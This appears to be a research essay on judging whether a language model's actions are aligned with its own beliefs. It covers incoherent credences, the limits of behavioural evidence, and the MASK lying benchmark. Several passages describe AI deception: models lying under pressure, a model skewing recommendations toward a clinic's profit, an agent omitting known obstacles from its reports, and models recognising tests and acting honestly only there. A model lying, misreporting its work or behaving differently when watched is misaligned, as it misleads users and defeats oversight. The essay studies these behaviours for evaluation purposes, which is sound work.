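Behavioural evidence is better at refuting a particular claim about a model's credence than at proving one. Suppose someone claims that a model's credence in rain is 0.3, but the model would rather win a prize if it rains than win the same prize if a red ball is drawn from an urn in which half the balls are red. If the model wants the prize and values it equally in either case, its credence in rain must be above 0.5, so the claim is false.

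The person who made the claim that the model's credence in rain is 0.3 could reply that the model likes betting on the weather. Offering the model a choice between the urn and a bet on dry weather can test this. If its credence in rain is above 0.5, it should prefer the urn. If its credence is 0.3 and it likes betting on the weather, it should prefer the bet on dry weather. Choosing the urn refutes the claim unless they can find another explanation.

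Conflicting answers across conversations can show that a model has no single fixed credence in a claim, once researchers have ruled out other explanations, such as chance and differences in wording. But they don't prove that the model has no beliefs at all, just as a person's inconsistency doesn't prove that the person has none.

No behavioural test can distinguish two explanations that predict the same behaviour in every situation tested. The woman who takes square roots will always make the same choices as the woman with coherent credences, so observing more choices won't tell them apart. More tests can help with the deceptive adviser if they include situations in which deception and honesty lead to different actions, but a capable deceiver might recognize some of those situations as tests and behave honestly.

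## What incoherence means for judging a model by its own beliefs

An adviser that recommends the wrong drug may have acted in good faith if its credences made that drug look best for the patient. This defence assumes that the adviser had definite credences. Many of the models tested so far gave conflicting answers about the same fact, and it isn't obvious what good faith would mean for them.

### The definition and what it assumes

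Let c(s) be a system's credence that the world is in state s, and let u(a, s) be how good action a would be for the principal in that state. The action is aligned relative to belief if, for every other available action b,

Σ c(s) × u(a, s) ≥ Σ c(s) × u(b, s)

where both sums cover all the possible states. This is nearly the textbook rule for a rational agent, which Yamin and colleagues take as their starting point. In the textbook rule u is the agent's own utility, and here it is the principal's. The states can include facts about the principal, so the assistant who buys apples for an employer who prefers oranges can still meet the definition.

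Every term in the formula uses the same function c. Suppose a patient has an infection that is either bacterial or viral and can take only one of two drugs. The right drug is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, so the antibiotic is the better choice if the credence in a bacterial infection is above 0.50. In one conversation, a model gives a probability of 0.40 that the infection is bacterial. In another, with the same case notes, it gives a probability of 0.45 that the infection is not bacterial.

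The first answer makes the antibiotic worth 0.40 and the antiviral 0.60. The second implies a credence of 0.55 in a bacterial infection, which makes the antibiotic worth 0.55 and the antiviral 0.45. If the model recommends the antibiotic, it chose the drug it considered worse for the patient according to the first answer but better according to the second, and the definition gives no way to decide which answer to use.

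### Three ways to reach a verdict

An evaluator could replace the model's answers with the nearest coherent ones. Andrews and Sarkar measure distance by the largest change to any one answer, which makes the nearest pair 0.475 for a bacterial infection and 0.525 for a viral one. Under those probabilities, the model should have recommended the antiviral. Other methods give slightly different numbers, such as 0.471 for a bacterial infection if the evaluator scales both answers up until they add to 1.

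The choice of questions matters more than the choice of distance measure. Suppose the evaluator also rewords the question about a bacterial infection, and the model answers 0.64. The nearest coherent credence is then 0.52, and the antibiotic becomes the better drug. This method is also an odd test of good faith, because the model may never have acted on 0.475 in any conversation. The number is more useful for treating the patient based on the model's answers than for judging the model.

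A more cautious evaluator could give a verdict only when every credence from 0.40 to 0.55 supports it. She then could not judge the choice between the two drugs, but she could still rule out some recommendations. For example, if doing nothing is worth 0.3 whatever the infection, it is never the best option, because at every credence one of the drugs is worth at least 0.5.

Under this rule, a model can avoid failing by being incoherent. A model that gave 0.05 to a bacterial infection and 0.05 to a viral one would have a range from 0.05 to 0.95, and it could recommend either drug without failing. An evaluator who uses the rule therefore has to count a wide range as a separate fault.

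The remaining option is to use whichever credence was active when the model decided, which is how we usually judge people. If a doctor thought an infection was probably bacterial when she wrote the prescription, it hardly matters that she might have answered a differently worded question another way the week before. Smolin and Wilder's results give this option some support, since probabilities from the same line of reasoning as a decision usually predicted it best.

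The table shows which drug each method would recommend as the threshold changes. For example, the threshold would be below 0.50 if an untreated bacterial infection did more harm than an untreated viral one.

| Antibiotic is better above | Nearest coherent credence (0.475) | Whole range (0.40 to 0.55) | Active credence of 0.40 | Active credence of 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Antibiotic | Antibiotic | Antibiotic | Antibiotic |
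| 0.45 | Antibiotic | No verdict | Antiviral | Antibiotic |
| 0.50 | Antiviral | No verdict | Antiviral | Antibiotic |
| 0.60 | Antiviral | Antiviral | Antiviral | Antiviral |

The active credence seems the best standard for judging a single decision, because whether the model acted in good faith depends on what it believed at the time. But the evaluator has to measure that credence separately from the choice. If she infers it from the choice by assuming that the model was trying to help, she will judge every choice to be in good faith.

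She also has to look at more than one conversation. A model's reasoning might lead it to a credence of 0.55 whenever the clinic earns a commission on antibiotics and 0.40 whenever it doesn't. Each recommendation would fit the credence the model reached in that conversation, yet its recommendations as a whole would serve the clinic.

### How much a shift in credence can matter

Incoherence affects the verdict only when the decision is close enough, and we can calculate how close. Let d₁ be how much better the antibiotic is than the antiviral if the infection is bacterial, and d₀ how much better it is if the infection is viral. At a credence of c in a bacterial infection, the antibiotic's expected advantage is

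c × d₁ + (1 − c) × d₀

Raising the credence by e changes the comparison by e × (d₁ − d₀). If all utilities lie between 0 and 1, d₁ and d₀ each lie between −1 and 1, so they differ by at most 2. A shift of e in the credence therefore changes the comparison by at most 2e.

The two drugs are the worst case, because d₁ is 1 and d₀ is −1. When the probability rises from 0.40 to 0.55, the antibiotic's advantage rises from −0.20 to 0.10. That change of 0.30 is exactly twice the 0.15 change in probability. An action that was ahead by more than 0.30 at either end of the range would still be ahead at the other end.

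The bound also connects arbitrage profit to decisions. Andrews and Sarkar's measure of arbitrage profit equals the distance from a model's forecasts to the nearest coherent ones, so if the profit is k, correcting any one answer changes the comparison of two actions by at most 2k. For GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts of stock returns, this limit is about 0.004 on average. For Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent model in that experiment, it is about 0.40, or two fifths of the distance from the worst outcome to the best.

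A small fraction of that distance can still be large. If the best and worst outcomes differ by a million lives, 0.004 of it is 4,000 lives. Errors can also add up when a decision depends on more than two possibilities. If a patient might have any of ten diseases, and each credence shifts by 0.02, the comparison between two treatments can change by as much as 0.20.

Low average losses don't prove good faith. Suppose a model recommends the more profitable of two drugs whenever they are almost equally good for the patient. Patients lose very little on average, and incoherence could explain any single choice. But over 1,000 such decisions, random errors would sometimes favour each drug, while this model would pick the more profitable one every time. That pattern needs an explanation, though it may be an innocent one.

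### Telling confusion from bad faith

The simplest explanation for the answers of 0.40 and 0.45 is noise. If noise caused the conflict, the average answers over many runs will add up to about 1. Noise explained little of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence, so an evaluator can't assume that noise is the cause here.

If the averages stay apart and the gap depends on the wording, the cause is a framing effect. For example, the model might give too low a probability to whatever the question names, whether that is "bacterial" or "not bacterial". Framing effects are harder to identify in choices than in stated probabilities. Smolin and Wilder, for instance, decline to call weaker models' extra caution about bets irrational, because a dislike of risk could also explain it.

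Limited reasoning is a third possible cause. The gap should then shrink when the model reasons for longer or sees the related questions together, as happened when GPT-OSS-120B got all 14 questions in one prompt. Andrews and Sarkar also found that adding a second stock's returns to the prompt made the model less coherent even about the first stock, as we might expect if it had too much to keep track of. Another of their results fits this explanation less well. The model's next-day forecasts were more coherent when the prompt told it to consider the next three days than when it told it to consider the next two.

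A well-meaning model could still suffer from noise, framing effects or limited reasoning. These flaws make it less competent and easier to manipulate. For example, a salesman who knows how wording affects the model can choose the question that gets his drug recommended, but that doesn't show that the model is trying to help him sell it.

The more worrying possibility is that the answers depend on who gains from them. An experimenter can test for this by keeping the evidence fixed and changing only the stakes. One of Andrews and Sarkar's irrelevant notes comes close to such a test. It said that the person asking had about 10% of their savings invested in the company, and it made GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts significantly less coherent. However, the note about having had coffee also made them significantly less coherent, though it had no bearing on the stakes, so the investment note may have been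 just a distraction.

Arbitrage profit is also the wrong measure for detecting a motive. A model that wanted to reassure an investor could raise the probability of a gain from 0.5 to 0.6 and lower the probability of a loss to match, and its answers would still be coherent and yield no arbitrage profit. The experimenter has to compare the probabilities themselves to see whether they move in the direction someone would want.

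A better experiment would show the model the same case notes twice, once for a clinic that profits from antibiotics and once for a clinic that profits from antivirals. If its probability of a bacterial infection is 0.55 in the first case and 0.40 in the second, the profit seems to be affecting the answer. If the probability rises equally in both, any mention of money may have the same effect, which suggests framing. The experimenter should also tell the model that she assigned the clinics at random. Otherwise it could reasonably infer that a clinic selling antibiotics attracts more patients with bacterial infections.

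Yamin and colleagues' test of prize independence changed how the models' answers would be scored, not who would benefit from them, so it provides little evidence about this kind of motive.

Even a clear effect of profit would not show whether profit changed the model's credence or only its report. If the credence changed, other responses that depend on it should change too, such as which laboratory tests the model orders. If only the report changed, the model might give the patient a probability of 0.55 while ordering the tests that make sense at 0.40.

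This difference matters because the definition of belief-relative alignment is too weak to exclude wishful thinking. A model that misreports its credence to sell antibiotics fails, because it recommends a drug that it expects to be worse for the patient. But if the commission really raises the model's credence to 0.55, the model passes, since it now expects the drug it recommends to be better. An evaluator who wants to exclude wishful thinking has to set a standard for how the model forms its beliefs as well as for how it acts on them.

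### Why behaviour alone can't reveal an irrational agent's goals

Even if the evaluator could see everything the model would do in any situation, she couldn't tell from this alone whether it was trying to help but reasoning badly, or pursuing something else and reasoning well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general result of this kind in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They studied programs that try to learn what people want by watching them, but the argument applies to any agent.

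They model an agent as a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the agent's biases, miscalculations and other departures from rationality. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two parts produce together. Even two rational agents can make the same choices with different beliefs and values, as Anna and Ben did. Here the observer also doesn't know how rational the agent is.

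The theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. The proof takes one line: for whatever behaviour the observer sees, there is a planner that produces it regardless of the reward function. Take an adviser that prescribes antibiotics to everyone with a cough. Armstrong and Mindermann's proofs use three extreme explanations, which in this case would be:

- The adviser is perfectly rational, and it values prescribing antibiotics to people with coughs and nothing else.
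- The adviser is perfectly irrational. It always does what it values least, and what it values least is prescribing antibiotics to people with coughs.
- The adviser has no goals and prescribes antibiotics anyway.

Scientists often use Occam's razor to choose between explanations that fit the evidence equally well, preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could generate it, and they show that preferring the simplest doesn't rule out the three extreme explanations. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the adviser's behaviour, and these three contain almost nothing else, so they are among the simplest available.

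A realistic explanation is probably longer because it has to specify how strong each bias is. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation of their behavior would have to include that difference. Armstrong and Mindermann argue this point informally and don't claim to have proved it.

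We also can't tell a helpful agent from a harmful one by comparing how simple the explanations of its behaviour are. One plausible account is that the adviser wants patients to recover and makes some mistakes. Reversing both its goal and its planning gives a second account, in which it wants patients to stay ill but pursues the opposite of its goal. Both accounts predict the same behaviour, and when they are written as programs, the second is longer only by the instructions for the two reversals.

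One possible reply is that simplicity depends on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the correct explanation is the single character "0" and every other explanation is very long. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but they argue that any reasonable language can express operations such as reversing a sign in a few instructions. Nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable, but it would be strange to judge the adviser using a language designed to produce that judgment.

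Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people constantly judge one another's goals and mistakes, and often agree. Since the theorem applies to people as well as machines, people must share some assumptions that don't come from observation or a preference for simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions", and they hope that a few of them, with enough data, would let a program infer the rest.

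Experiments on language models already use assumptions of this sort. Yamin and colleagues limit what a model can value, which rules out the perfectly rational adviser whose only goal is to do whatever it does. In Smolin and Wilder's formula, a higher latent belief always makes action more likely, which rules out agents that systematically defeat their own purposes.

Both studies therefore assume that the model is roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann think a similar assumption is too strong for people, because human mistakes are systematic and not just random. The assumption is more plausible for the strongest language models, whose responses showed little sign of framing effects, and least plausible for very incoherent models, whose good faith is also the hardest to judge.

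Researchers also have evidence about models that the theorem leaves out. They can examine and alter a model's internal states, and developers know what they trained it to do. This evidence could favour one explanation over another, but researchers would still need assumptions to decide which internal state is a goal and which is a belief. Asking the model what it wants also requires an assumption, because its answers are part of its behaviour and are informative only if it reports its goals honestly.

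### Comparing statements with elicited beliefs

A test for lying needs a similar assumption about when a model is honest. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a lie as a statement that differs from what the speaker believes and is meant to be accepted as true. To find out what a model believes, they ask it when it has no evident reason to lie.

The benchmark has 1,500 examples, each about a proposition with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. A pressure prompt puts the model in a situation where a false statement would be useful, such as writing a press statement. In separate conversations, the researchers ask about the same fact neutrally three times, and for yes-or-no propositions they add two indirect questions. Another language model extracts the claim from each response, and a program compares the claims. If the neutral answers conflict,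 the researchers record that the model has no belief and don't count its statement under pressure as a lie.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models from early 2025 or before. Grok 2 lied in 63% of examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. None of the leading models gave an explicitly honest answer in more than 46% of examples. In the examples that were neither lies nor honest answers, the model either evaded the question or lacked a belief about it. These models are long out of date, but the method still illustrates how judgments about honesty depend on beliefs.

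Treating conflicting answers as no belief is much like withholding a verdict unless the whole range agrees, and it has the same drawback. Suppose one model has consistent beliefs on 90 of 100 examples and another on only 50, and each lies on half of the examples where it has beliefs. The first tells 45 lies and the second 25. The benchmark's honesty score is the share of examples without a lie, so the more coherent model scores 55% and the less coherent one 75%, although they are equally dishonest about what they believe.

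One of the main results is that, across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Larger models also gave consistent neutral answers more often, so they had more chances to give answers that the benchmark counts as lies. This may explain part of the apparent decline in honesty.

In a separate analysis, Ren and colleagues tried to explain the models' lying by their values. They inferred each model's utilities from its preferences among outcomes such as returning a lost wallet and hiding a defect from a client. Models that valued honesty more lied less. The correlation was −0.52 with examples where the model had no consistent belief included, and stronger without them. The researchers excluded models if a utility function predicted their preferences with less than 80% accuracy. This was sensible, but it limits the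 analysis to models that are close to rational in this respect, where Armstrong and Mindermann's problem is least severe.

The neutral answers also show what a model believes in a neutral conversation, which may differ from what it believed under pressure. Ren and colleagues tried to keep the pressure prompts from changing the models' beliefs, for example by avoiding claims that new evidence had appeared. They also asked GPT-4o afterwards, without the pressure, whether its statement had been true. Its replies agreed with the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases. This is good evidence that the model could recognize its false statements as false, but it could have worked this out only when asked.

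With one type of prompt in the benchmark, researchers don't need to elicit the model's belief. The prompt privately gives the model the relevant facts and encourages it to tell the user something else, so researchers need to assume only that the model believes what it has just read. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), a later paper that uses the benchmark, lists this as one of the benchmark's six types of pressure prompt.

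The benchmark covers false statements but not misleading omissions, a gap that matters for newer models. In OpenAI's tests, as summarized in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), two models from November 2026 were more likely than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. An agent that doesn't report that a file was missing can mislead its user without saying anything that contradicts its beliefs.

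Strategic misreporting is a harder problem, because a model could also answer the neutral questions falsely. If it gave the same false answer under pressure, the benchmark would record it as honest but mistaken. A model that recognized the pressure prompt as a test could instead tell the truth there and lie elsewhere. Ren and colleagues avoided names such as "John Doe" and "ABC Company" partly because they make a prompt look artificial.

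Models seem to be getting better at recognizing tests. According to Mowshowitz's summary of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, which was already highly aware of being tested and did not always say so. The neutral questions reveal a model's beliefs only if it answers them as it would outside a test. A model that recognizes a test may still do so, but asking more questions in the same style wouldn't show whether it does.
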